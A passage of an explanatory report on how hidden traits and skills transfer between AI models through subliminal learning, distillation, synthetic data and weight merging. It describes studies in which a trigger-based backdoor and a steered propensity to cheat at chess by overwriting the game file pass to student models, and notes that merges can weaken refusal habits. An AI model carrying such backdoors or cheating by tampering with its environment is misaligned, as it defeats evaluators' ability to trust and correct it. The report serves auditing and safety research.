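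The theorem also covers only one small training step, while real training takes thousands. At each step of a full run of the digit experiment, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that improved imitation with the direction that would have improved digit classification. The two agreed on 78% of steps, but only slightly. Their average cosine similarity was 0.0075, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. When the researchers removed this small shared component from the training steps, the student imitated the extra outputs just as well, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.1%. A slight bias sustained through training was apparently enough to teach most of the skill.

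### Letter counting, a random network, a backdoor and chess

A love of owls is a poor stand-in for a dangerous skill, because anyone can produce it with a one-line prompt. *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested whether more complex traits transfer, using models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each teacher and its student shared a base model.

| Trait | The student's training data | Before training | Student | Teacher |
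|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counting letters | 11,000 answers to ordinary instructions, as text | 27.3% correct | 59.8% | 95.2% |
| Predicting a random network | 250,000 lists of words and 10,000 ordinary answers, with the teacher's probabilities | 0.1% of answers in a valid format | R² of 0.38 | R² of 0.92 |
| Answering in French after a female name | About 90,000 number sequences, with the teacher's probabilities | No French | 23.5% | 95.5% |
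| Cheating at chess | 100,000 number sequences, with the teacher's probabilities | 10.9% of games | 58.3% | Nearly all games |

The letter-counting result is the most persuasive evidence about skills. Each question gave a string of 11 to 13 unfamiliar words and asked how often a certain letter occurred. The teacher learned from 39,600 of these questions and then answered ordinary instructions. The researchers removed any prompts and answers containing words related to letter counting or spelling. The student trained on the remaining text, without the teacher's probabilities, and recovered 48% of the gap. On questions where the count was between 11 and 15, higher than any the teacher had practised, the student got 11.1% right, compared with 0.1% for the original model.

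This figure comes from the more favourable of two set-ups, in which the adapters changed only the attention layers, which combine information from different places in the text. With adapters on all the usual layers, which is closer to normal practice, the student reached 44.1%, closing about 24% of the gap. A control student, trained on the original model's answers to the same instructions, stayed at 26.6%. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with an older 7-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, and their students also improved over controls.

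Training may have only strengthened an ability the original model already had, since it could count letters some of the time. Prompting was much less effective at bringing out that ability. The best system prompt that Dubiński and colleagues tried raised accuracy to only 29.8%, and adding solved examples made the model worse. Whether training taught the skill or strengthened it may not matter much to someone running a fleet, because an earlier evaluation result of 27% would no longer be accurate for a model that now scores 60%.

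To test an ability that no base model could have, the researchers generated a small neural network with random weights that turns four whole numbers into four others. The teacher needed 50,000 examples to learn to predict its outputs. R² measures how much of the variation in the outputs the predictions explain, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. The teacher scored 0.92 and the student 0.38, but a simple linear formula fitted to the same examples gets 0.27. Only the student's score above 0.27 shows it learning the network's more complicated behaviour, and it recovered about 17% of what the teacher had learned beyond the linear formula. This was also the best of three results. The researchers tried two other random networks, and those students reached 0.21 and 0.25, slightly below the linear formula each time, though they had clearly learned something about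 a task they never saw, including the format of the answers.

This transfer depended on the teacher's probabilities. The researchers removed digits, number words and other task-related words from both the probabilities and the text, and the student still learned. A student trained only on the teacher's text got an R² of 0.00, though it too learned to reply with four whole numbers. The text-only result offers limited reassurance because several large labs now use the teacher's probabilities in training.

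The backdoor experiment suggests that plain text may be a slower channel. The teacher had learned to answer in French when a question contained a female name. Across three runs, students trained on its numbers answered in French on 15.0% to 38.8% of such questions, and never when the name was male or absent. They also answered in French for female names that the teacher hadn't trained on. The backdoor also transferred through sampled text alone, but the student needed 50 times as much data and was erratic. It answered in French 17.0% of the time at one late checkpoint and 8.5% at the last. Nobody has tried the random network with 50 times as much text, so the 0.00 shouldn't count as proof of a barrier.

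The chess result concerns a propensity to cheat. The agent faces a chess engine it can beat only by cheating, for instance by overwriting the file that stores the position. The teacher cheated because of a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal values to push its behaviour in some direction. Its students trained only on numbers, yet they tried to cheat in 58.3% of games and won 43.2%, whereas students of unsteered or randomly steered teachers cheated in at most 7.3%. Each rate comes from only 64 games per student, but all three students of the steered teacher had cheating rates of 50% or more. The original model already cheated in 10.9% of games, so it had some ability to cheat before training, and training seems mainly to have made it more likely to try.

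### Must the two models share a base?

Cloud and colleagues found that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed on a preference to a student with the same base, but not to one based on Qwen2.5. Dubiński and colleagues got the same result for a skill. They trained a Nemotron model on the letter-counting teacher's answers, and it scored 9.5%, against 9.3% for a control and 9.8% for the untrained model. Nemotron could learn the task, since direct training raised its score to 80.9%.

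*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) nevertheless found transfer between models that shared almost nothing. The study used small base models from two open families, Pythia and OLMo, some of which differ only in their random starting weights or in the order of their training data. Teachers with a favourite animal wrote number sequences, and students trained on those sequences. The table below counts the runs in which a student was more likely to name the animal than every control student was. The increases are in percentage points and cover only those runs.

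| Teacher and student | Share of runs above every control | Median increase | Largest increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 | 98.9 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 | 85.7 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 | 29.2 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 | 61.1 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 | 50.2 |
| OLMo models with different starting weights and training text | 37% | 2.5 | 12.2 |
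| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 | 44.8 |
| One Pythia model, one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 | 18.9 |

Chance doesn't explain the low rows. Among Pythia models that differed in both starting weights and data order, 5,010 runs beat every control, while randomly relabelling the runs would rarely produce more than 586. But the typical increase is tiny compared with the same-model case. Many of the strongest cross-model results in Pythia also came after long training that damaged the student's general language ability, and a commercial developer wouldn't tolerate that damage. In OLMo the damage was slight.

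Feng and colleagues found a similar imbalance in larger models. They trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher that favored cats. The Qwen student named cats in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings, while the Llama student did so in a few percent, up from zero.

The findings are compatible. The theorem only gives conditions that guarantee transfer, so weak transfer under other conditions doesn't contradict it. Tang and colleagues also used a far more sensitive test, with thousands of runs and a measure that could detect a small rise in the probability of one word. The Nemotron students had to give exact counts, and a similarly small effect would hardly change how many they got right. A favourite animal is probably also much simpler to pass on than a procedure for counting. For skills, the evidence so far favours the shared-base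 rule, but it comes from very few experiments. Nobody seems to have tested a skill across different bases nearly as thoroughly as Tang and colleagues tested favourite animals.

Tang and colleagues also ran on-policy distillation, in which students continued ordinary text and learned from the teacher's probabilities. The preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. Some of this transfer was hardly subliminal. Although the text never mentioned the animal, the teacher gave its name a raised probability at many positions, and the student could learn from that directly. When the researchers removed animal names from the calculation, almost nothing passed from a small Pythia model to a larger one, but some of the effect survived between copies of the same model.

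Other apparent exceptions may also depend on meaning. In phantom transfer, a teacher that favours a country or religion answers ordinary instructions, and students from other model families can pick up the preference even after filters have removed explicit references. In the published data for a teacher that favoured Catholicism, Feng and colleagues found a word such as "grace" or "reverence" in about one example in 200. When a stronger model did the filtering, students picked up the preference about half as often at the lowest adapter rank.

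A model that only grades answers can pass on a trait too. In logit-linear selection, the grading model scores pairs of existing answers by how much a biasing prompt would shift its preference between them, and the developer trains a student model only on the top-scoring pairs. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that these effects transfer to different student models.

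Operators also can't always tell whether two models share a base. Cloud and colleagues saw traits pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and thought this was probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same checkpoint.

Even within one model family, a model's effect on a copy of itself is a poor guide to its effect on other models. Tang and colleagues found that the ability to pass on a preference and the ability to pick one up develop at different times. Some half-trained Pythia checkpoints passed on preferences well but were poor at picking them up. A lab that distilled such a checkpoint into an identical copy might find very little transfer and wrongly conclude that the checkpoint was a safe teacher for the finished model.

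### Competing explanations

Amir Zur and colleagues proposed early on that certain number tokens and animal names are entangled inside a model, so that making one more likely also makes the other more likely. According to *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), Simon Schrodi and colleagues then found that preferences transfer even without the entangled tokens. Schrodi's team traced much of the signal to the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would continue a sequence differently. This locates the signal but doesn't explain how it produces a preference for cats.

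Blank and colleagues propose that a system prompt such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector. Adding a vector to a model's internal values has effects related to the vector's meaning, such as more mentions of cats, and accidental effects that depend on that model's weights, such as a slight shift in which numbers it tends to produce. A filter removes the mentions of cats but leaves the shifted numbers. If the student is a copy of the same model, the easiest way for it to reproduce those numbers is to learn the same vector, which also gives it the preference for cats. In a different model, the vector for cats would shift the numbers differently, so a student built on that model wouldn't acquire the preference by learning to match them.

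Their experiments support this for preferences. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost nothing transferred. Adding the student's learned vector to the original model made it favour cats, and cancelling that vector in the student removed more than half of the effect. They tested 16 animals, and the preferences that failed to transfer were the same ones that steering could not produce. In their Qwen model, the vector neither reproduced nor removed the whole effect, so Blank and colleagues don't claim that it is a complete explanation.

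A single vector doesn't seem to be enough for skills, which suggests that students learn something broader than a shift in one direction. Dubiński and colleagues trained vectors directly on the correct answers, which gave them a big advantage over students that had never seen the tasks. On the random network, the best vector matched the student's R² of 0.39. When the researchers added 0.5 to every input, so that the numbers fell between those in the training examples, the vector's R² dropped to 0.11 and the student's to 0.29. In letter counting, the vector reached 48.8%, compared with 59.8% for the best student, and got none of the higher counts right. These vectors acted at one layer and one position in the text, so a richer form of steering might do better.

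Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, argue that the link between a preference and a pattern of numbers is essentially an accident of the model's weights. They added random noise to a model's weights before using it as both teacher and student. The transfer became 1.9 times stronger in a Gemma model and 1.3 times stronger in a Llama model, whereas noise should have weakened it if the link depended on learned associations, such as one between cats and the number nine. This fits the shared-base rule well, because two separately trained models would not have the same accidental links.

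Hadley and Gultepe also found that students of steered teachers learn something very similar to the steering vector, while students of prompted teachers do not. This seems to contradict Blank and colleagues. Part of the disagreement may come from the measurements. Blank and colleagues compared each student with the shift that the teacher's own prompt produced, while Hadley and Gultepe compared their students with a vector built from requests to talk about the animal, which may differ from that shift. However, the choice of comparison doesn't explain why Hadley and Gultepe also failed to train a working vector directly from a prompted teacher's numbers.

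The student's training method also matters. On 25,800 number sequences, Feng and colleagues' fully fine-tuned student named cats 3% of the time, while a student with a rank-1 adapter, the smallest possible, did so 87% of the time. With 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also produced strong subliminal learning, which is evidence against earlier researchers' suggestion that the effect was a quirk of low-rank adapters. Feng and colleagues suggest that a preference is a simple change to the model, so it is favoured by anything that pushes training towards simple changes, such as a small adapter, a penalty on large updates or more varied examples. More complex traits may need a larger adapter. The French backdoor transferred best at ranks 3 to 8 and not at all under full fine-tuning, while letter counting transferred about equally at every rank from 1 to 128 and roughly half as well under full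 fine-tuning.

Small adapters seem to pick up unwanted traits from a teacher with the same base model more readily than the other options do. This is awkward for companies that customise a fleet of models with adapters, because they might reasonably assume that a small adapter limits how much a model can change.

Researchers also disagree about which part of the data carries the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's sequences with numbers drawn at random, preserving only how often each number appeared. Between 40% and 92% of the transfer survived in Pythia, compared with 5% to 36% in OLMo. Earlier teams found that shuffling the numbers across answers removed most of the effect in larger chat models. An auditor who learned to spot the signal in one model's output might therefore miss it in another's.

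### What content filters miss

A content filter removes examples that show or mention something unwanted. None of the filters in the main experiments stopped the transfer, even though their designers knew exactly which trait to look for. A company screening a teacher's output for dangerous skills would usually know less about what to look for.

Restricting the subject of the training data weakens the transfer but does not stop it. When Li and colleagues' teacher model, which favoured cats, answered medical questions instead of continuing number sequences, the share of students' answers that named cats fell from 90.8% to 34.3%, still about ten times the normal rate. Hadley and Gultepe note that shuffling or paraphrasing the data destroyed the signal in earlier studies, but a worked software repair is unusable once shuffled. Among methods that act during training, Kitkana and Arora's removal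 of the shared component works only if the developer already has a test for the skill in question. They also tried a published defence that keeps the student close to the original model early in training, but it reduced accuracy on digits only from 55.3% to 49.0%.

Using a teacher with a different base model from the student's would probably prevent more unintended transfer than any filter. The drawback is that it would also teach the intended skill less well, because similarity to the student helps a specialist pass on both.

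Filters are still worthwhile, since skills that the data openly demonstrates transfer much better. The best subliminal result for a skill, 48% of the gap, is far below most of Xiaomi's results. In the earlier example of a coding fleet, the checkpoint's skill at finding exploitable flaws would most likely reach the adapter through repairs that involve such flaws, so filtering those out should reduce the transfer considerably. The engineers couldn't assume that it had fallen to zero, because the checkpoint and the fleet's model might share a base. We don't know how much would remain. Dubiński and colleagues note that commercial datasets are larger and more varied than theirs and may overlap with the skill. This could make transfer stronger, but they didn't test it.

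Researchers are developing ways to look for hidden traits in the training data or the student. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects* describes a method of searching for a prompt that would explain the data, which recovered prompts reflecting hidden traits such as sycophancy. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the trait of nearly every student from its weights alone. They also found that a preference the student learned from numbers appeared in pictures when an image generator used the student to interpret prompts. These detection methods have worked on preferences and personality traits that a few words can describe, but a skill such as predicting a random network has no such description.

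Auditors may be looking for the wrong trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student sometimes gains a different trait more strongly than the one its teacher had. Testing the teacher's behaviour isn't enough to predict what it will pass on, either. Tang and colleagues trained teachers on documents about how much people love bears, with the key statements at either the start or the end. The teachers showed about the same fondness for bears, but those trained with the statements at the start passed on much less of it. A reviewer therefore needs to know what a teacher was trained on, as well as how it scored on tests, to judge what it might pass on.

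## What does synthetic data carry, and what do the large extraction campaigns show?

Synthetic data passes on the skills it demonstrates, and a few hundred good examples can noticeably change what a weak agent can do. The largest real case is the alleged use of American models' outputs by Chinese AI companies. It shows how much material developers will collect from a model they don't control. It is much weaker evidence of how much skill the material passed on, because nobody has published a comparison of the same model trained with and without it.

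### Answers, tasks, trajectories and grades

The most familiar synthetic data is answers that the student learns to reproduce, but a model can also write the tasks. Reinforcement learning needs problems and a way to check the student's results, so a coding task might be a program with a planted fault, plus tests that pass only once the fault is fixed. The student never sees a solution written by the model that made the task, but that model's choice of tasks determines what the student practises. If most of the planted faults are memory errors, the student gets good at finding memory errors, which account for many exploitable flaws. Good tasks are also scarce. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the openly documented language model Olmo 3, says in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that getting the prompts is now often the hardest part of building a fine-tuning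 dataset.

A developer can also record a model while it works as an agent. The record, called a trajectory, contains the instructions, every command the agent issued and what the computer returned. The student usually learns to predict only the agent's turns, with the computer's output as context. A finished repair shows which lines to change, but a trajectory also shows how the agent found those lines, what it did when a test failed and when it abandoned an idea, which together make up most of a skill like hacking.

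Grading leaves the smallest record. Suppose a student model writes four answers to a problem and a grader scores them 9, 4, 4 and 3 out of 10. A common form of reinforcement learning subtracts the average score, here 5, so the answers count as +4, −1, −1 and −2. Training then makes the first answer more likely and the other three less likely. The grader has contributed only four numbers, and the developer has little reason to keep them after the update.

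A grader that only gives scores can't add a step that none of the answers contains, but it can turn a rare success into a habit. Suppose the student has a 5% chance of solving any given task and makes 16 independent attempts at each one. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is

1 − 0.95¹⁶ = 0.56

A grader that reliably recognises success can therefore find a correct example for more than half of the tasks, even though the student writing the answers fails 19 times out of 20. The developer trains the student on those examples and repeats the cycle with the improved student. This wouldn't work if the student had no chance of success.

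In the earlier example of a coding fleet, a grader chose 10,000 repairs out of 50,000. That choice can carry at most about 36,000 bits of information, or 4.5 kilobytes. This is tiny compared with the repairs themselves, but more than enough to favour repairs with exploitable flaws.

### Small agents trained on a stronger agent's work

A weak agent can improve substantially after training on a few hundred examples. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Jiayi Pan, Xingyao Wang, Graham Neubig and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned open Qwen models on 491 trajectories in which GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet successfully repaired code in real Python projects. On SWE-Bench Verified, the 32-billion-parameter model's score rose from 7.0% to 20.6%, and the 7-billion-parameter model's rose from 1.8% to 10.6%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 53% with the same agent software, so the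 larger student closed roughly 30% of the gap to its better teacher.

In *SWE-smith*, John Yang, Kilian Lieret, Carlos Jimenez and colleagues planted faults in 128 public code projects, partly with language models, and then recorded Claude 3.7 Sonnet's attempts to repair them. The same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on about 5,000 successful attempts, scored 40.2% on SWE-Bench Verified. It had ten times as many examples as Pan's student, but it also had a stronger teacher and different agent software, so the two results don't show how much the extra data helped.

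Both students were weak by current standards, and a strong student would probably gain less from a few hundred examples. But most of the skills that worry evaluators are narrow, and a generally strong model can have had little training in one of them.

Both teams selected trajectories by whether the repair passed its tests. The tests check only the result, so a run that takes a reckless shortcut passes as easily as a careful one. Student models can learn such habits too, as the earlier experiment on unsafe preferences in agents showed.

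### What the companies sought

Most of the 16 million exchanges that Anthropic reported in February 2026 came from a single company, MiniMax.

| Company | Exchanges with Claude | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on many kinds of task; grading against rubrics; inoffensive answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agentic reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; interpreting images |
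| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Agentic coding; using and coordinating tools |

Anthropic's account of the campaigns includes answers, tasks and grades. The company says such campaigns aim either to collect good responses for direct training or to generate tens of thousands of unique tasks for reinforcement learning. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was interested in sensitive questions because it wanted to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored topics, which would be a deliberate transfer of a propensity.

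Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting data, and within 24 hours MiniMax had moved nearly half its traffic to that model. A provenance record that listed "Claude" as MiniMax's teacher would therefore cover at least two models, with different skills and safety tests.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, describes a narrower attempt to extract its models' protected reasoning, the internal record of a model working through a task. Worked reasoning is especially useful for training, as DeepSeek's R1 results showed. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. By 28 July, when OpenAI says it fully disrupted the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. OpenAI attributed a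 "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this. It called the activity consistent with distillation, which is a weaker claim than saying someone trained a model on the results.

Joint advisory AA26-251A, from the NSA, CISA and FBI, covers more companies and a longer period. The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. They say the first five all sought coding or agentic skills, and that Alibaba also sought customer-service dialogue and image creation, and DeepSeek legal and creative writing. Neither the agencies' descriptions of those five companies' aims nor Anthropic's descriptions mention hacking. Any hacking skill these campaigns passed on probably came with the programming skill.

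Some of the advisory's dates conflict. It says DeepSeek distilled a list of models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3, but the list includes GPT-5, released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released that September. The original R1 came out in January 2025, before either of them. DeepSeek later published updated versions of R1 and V3, which could explain some of the mismatch, but the list is not a reliable guide to which teacher trained which student.

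These skills can also reach companies that never used the original model. According to Fortune (2026), the American startup Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model, and Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, Composer 2. If Moonshot trained those Kimi models on Claude's answers, Inkling and Composer 2 may be derived partly from Claude. Their makers could record every model they used and still leave Claude out, because only Moonshot knows exactly what went into Kimi.

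### The replies

In July 2026, Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology adviser, accused Moonshot of using Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days must be a Guinness world record, according to *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 on 9 June, so Moonshot had about five weeks. That is very little time to build a model of nearly 3 trillion parameters, but it is enough to add new material to the last stages of training.

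China's Ministry of Commerce gave the government's first direct response. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with a short introduction, reports that the ministry flatly rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Distillation is widespread in both, and American officials agree that much of it is legitimate. In Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), Kratsios says legitimate distillation "plays a vital role" in open innovation.

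Outside researchers also objected. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that they pointed to the lack of evidence, and some to K3's own technical innovations. Lambert (2026), in *The Distillation Panic*, argues that the term "distillation attacks" lumps fraud and breaches of terms of service together with a technique that every lab uses. He worries that the confusion is leading Congress towards measures that would hurt American companies building on Chinese models.

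### How much did the campaigns contribute?

The agencies call distillation the "critical core" of these companies' AI development, citing the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. This is good evidence that the companies valued the data, but weak evidence of how much the data improved their models. A White House memo of April 2026, NSTM-4, claims more modestly that the copies do not match the originals' full performance. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that distillation still matters because Chinese developers keep the gains from each new generation of American models.

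In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, written just after Anthropic's February announcement, Lambert says DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. For Moonshot and MiniMax together, he assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates a total of 150 to 400 billion tokens, compared with about 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning dataset. He concludes that this much data could meaningfully improve a model's later training, but he would not call it a crucial factor in what the Chinese labs can do.

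His total depends on the assumed length. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, the same campaigns would have produced about 16 billion tokens, less than Olmo 3's dataset. The number of exchanges isn't decisive either. DeepSeek trained its distilled R1 students on about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good ones wouldn't have been trivial for that purpose. However, many of DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude were for grading or sensitive questions.

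Lambert later argued that distillation is becoming less important. In his view, a teacher's answers mostly give the student a basic pattern of reasoning to start from in a new area. The long process of filtering, further data generation and reinforcement learning that follows now accounts for a larger share of the final performance, he argued. The analyst Ben Thompson had suggested that Chinese labs distil during reinforcement learning itself. Lambert replied that grading at that stage is messy, that a model like Fable is too expensive to use for it, and that DeepSeek's grading requests were probably a small experiment.

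He also thinks Fable 5 probably had no impact on Kimi K3, because of the timing. This contradicts the agencies' account of K3, and the dates alone don't show which is right. Moonshot could show what it used and Anthropic what it sent, but neither has published enough for others to check.

The test results for K3 don't settle the question either. The Decoder reports that British and American government testers gave K3 a benchmark based on 41 flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser. K3 did much worse than the leading American models, and the article's headline suggests that distillation may explain why. That is plausible because Fable 5 filters hacking requests, but K3 may instead have been a weaker model or had less practice with that kind of work.

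Much of this dispute is about national competition, and so about how far behind the Chinese labs would be without American data. The commentary blog Interconnected predicts that losing access for good would be a temporary setback for some labs and would hurt independent companies most. Someone responsible for a fleet of agents, though, needs to know whether a particular teacher pushed a particular skill past a threshold. On the evidence so far, Lambert is probably right that these campaigns explain only part of the Chinese labs' overall progress. But the data isn't safe to ignore, because a dataset with a small effect on a model's average performance can have a large effect on one skill. Pan's student models improved sharply after training on 491 trajectories, and Lambert himself says that distillation can produce massive improvements in areas where a lab has no training process of its own.

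An operator also can't assume that the most capable ancestor had the most influence. Lambert reports that teams building open reasoning models have struggled to use the strongest models as teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. A provenance record that listed only the famous teachers could therefore miss the most influential one.

According to the advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, MiniMax also used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to generate, analyse and refine code for its internal software. If that included the software that trains or tests its models, Claude affected the results without supplying any training examples, so no dataset would reveal its influence.

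### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

A developer can try to keep a dangerous skill out of the training data, but this has limits. In *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs*, Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026) found that training an open model on a safeguarded model's permitted answers recovered about 40% of a capability gap in hazardous chemistry.

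Moonshot tried removing data on a much larger scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, which builds on Kimi K3 with much further training. InternetUA's *Щоб не озброїти хакерів* (2026), citing Reuters, says that Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from the model's training text and reinforcement learning environments. Moonshot wanted to reduce the model's ability to find and exploit flaws while keeping its general programming skill. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the results on Moonshot's own test of exploiting real software flaws.

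| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| K3.1 Pro trained without the removal | 90.5% |
| K3.1 Pro as released | 81% |

The removal made the released model fail twice as many tasks as the unfiltered version, 19% against 9.5%. It also scored below DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash, which got 85.7% by Moonshot's count. Moonshot had said that it did not want open weights to extend the limits of what freely available models can do, and on this test the released model did not extend them.

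But most of the improvement remained. The new training still raised the score by 47.7 points after the removal, which is 83% of the 57.2 points it would have added otherwise. The model also remained a very strong programmer, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. The most likely explanation is that much of what a model needs for finding and exploiting flaws is ordinary programming skill and the persistence to work through a long task, and the model could still learn both from the remaining data.

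There are other possible explanations. K3.1 Pro started from K3, so it could have kept what K3 had learned about hacking, and the extra training may have made it better at using that knowledge. Moonshot's filters may also have missed relevant material. A model trained from scratch without any cybersecurity data might have scored much lower. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations, and one test can't show whether the removal affected some kinds of hacking more than others.

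The result also doesn't measure distillation. Moonshot hasn't said how much of the removed material came from another model, so the 9.5 points are the effect of all that material, whoever wrote it. The 81% score doesn't show how much of the remaining skill came from Claude or any other teacher.

This suggests that filtering would help the engineers in the coding-fleet example less than they might hope. Even if they removed every repair that involved an exploitable flaw, the agents might still become much better at exploiting flaws, because the remaining repairs would have made them better programmers.

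## What carries over when weights are merged or an adapter is shared?

Removing dangerous material from training data can't stop a model from gaining a skill through merged weights or an adapter. Merging combines the weights of trained models arithmetically, so there are no examples to filter at that stage, and someone who downloads an adapter may never see the data used to train it. In the best published results, a merged model kept almost everything that several specialist models had learned, but in a less favourable case it kept about a quarter and was worse at some skills than the original model had been before specialist training. Adapters work best on the base model they were trained on, and there is little evidence that they work on unrelated models.

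### Adding and cancelling changes

A task vector is a list of everything that fine-tuning changed in a model. To get it, subtract the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's weights, one by one:

task vector = fine-tuned weights − base weights

A merge adds several of these vectors to the base, each multiplied by a coefficient that sets how much it counts:

merged weights = base weights + a₁ × task vector 1 + a₂ × task vector 2 + …

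The general method is called Task Arithmetic. Plain averaging is the special case in which the coefficients are equal and add up to 1. *Generalizing Agentic Robotics via Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026) points out that averaging two specialists is the same as Task Arithmetic with both coefficients at 0.5.

In a simplified example where each model has only two weights, the base has weights of 1.0 and 2.0, a coding specialist has 1.6 and 2.2, and a mathematics specialist has 1.2 and 2.8. The coding task vector is (0.6, 0.2) and the mathematics one is (0.2, 0.8). With both coefficients at 1, the merged weights are 1.8 and 3.0. With both at 0.5, they are 1.4 and 2.5. Neither pair of weights existed before the merge, so no earlier test covered the resulting model.

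If the mathematics specialist's weights were instead 0.4 and 1.8, its task vector would be (−0.6, −0.2), the opposite of the coding specialist's. Adding the two would give zero, so the merge would return the base model and lose the effects of both models' training. Real task vectors have billions of entries and don't cancel completely, but they can conflict in many places. If one parent learned to refuse dangerous requests, a conflict with the other parent could weaken that habit while leaving the skills intact.

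The coefficients can matter as much as the choice of parents. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ReLoRA*, combined an adapter with the changes that later training had made to its base model. Accuracy on sorting newsgroup posts by topic was 35.6% with both coefficients at 1, and 77.2% with 0.6 for the base's changes and 1.9 for the adapter. Larger coefficients can also hurt performance. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, scaled up the changes that turn a base model into a chat model. The model followed 75.4% of instructions in a standard test when the changes were 1.1 times their normal size, but only 10.3% when they were twice their normal size. A record that names a merged model's parents but omits the coefficients therefore describes many possible models, ranging from useless to very capable.

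### What TIES and DARE do about conflicts

Suppose training changed the same weight in three specialist models by 0.6, 0.4 and −0.5. Averaging gives 0.17, which is much smaller in size than any of the three changes. Because the changes partly cancel, the merged model mostly loses what the three specialists learned at that weight.

TIES, a 2023 method, tries to prevent this in three steps. It first resets each specialist's smallest changes to zero, on the theory that they are mostly noise. At each remaining position, it then finds the dominant sign, which is positive here, and discards changes with the opposite sign. Finally, it averages what is left. In this example, TIES discards the −0.5 and the result is 0.5, so the first two specialists keep their change at nearly full strength while the third loses its change entirely.

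DARE, from 2024, deletes changes at random and scales up the rest to compensate. If it deletes 90% of them, it multiplies the rest by 10. A change of 0.02 then has a one in ten chance of becoming 0.2 and otherwise becomes 0, so its average is still 0.02. Because each vector has far fewer nonzero entries, two vectors are less likely to conflict at any given position.

In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes*, Chang, Wu and colleagues (2026) merged five specialists with DARE and tried deleting from 30% to 90% of each one's changes. The average score moved by at most 0.4 points. The skills were apparently spread so widely through the weights that a random tenth of the changes could carry them. A company that discards most of an ancestor's changes therefore can't assume it has removed that ancestor's skill.

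### Why the parents usually need a common base

Merging adds weights position by position, so each position has to do the same job in every parent. Suppose one layer of a network has two units, the first responding to brackets and the second to quotation marks. A network that started from different random weights might have learned the same two units in the opposite order. Both networks work equally well, but when their weights are averaged, each unit responds weakly to both symbols and the merged network can no longer distinguish them. A layer with just ten units has 3,628,800 possible orderings, and real layers have thousands of units.

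Models that descend from one base avoid this problem because fine-tuning rarely changes which unit does what. They also tend to stay in the same region of low loss, according to Song and Zheng (2026), in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models*, a survey of the field. That means the points between two such models are usually good models too. The survey gives a limit on the damage from averaging two models:

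loss of the average − average of the two losses ≤ (c / 8) × d²

Here d is the distance between the two sets of weights, and c is a limit on how sharply the loss can curve. Doubling d quadruples the possible damage. A shared base helps by keeping d small, but long or intensive fine-tuning increases it.

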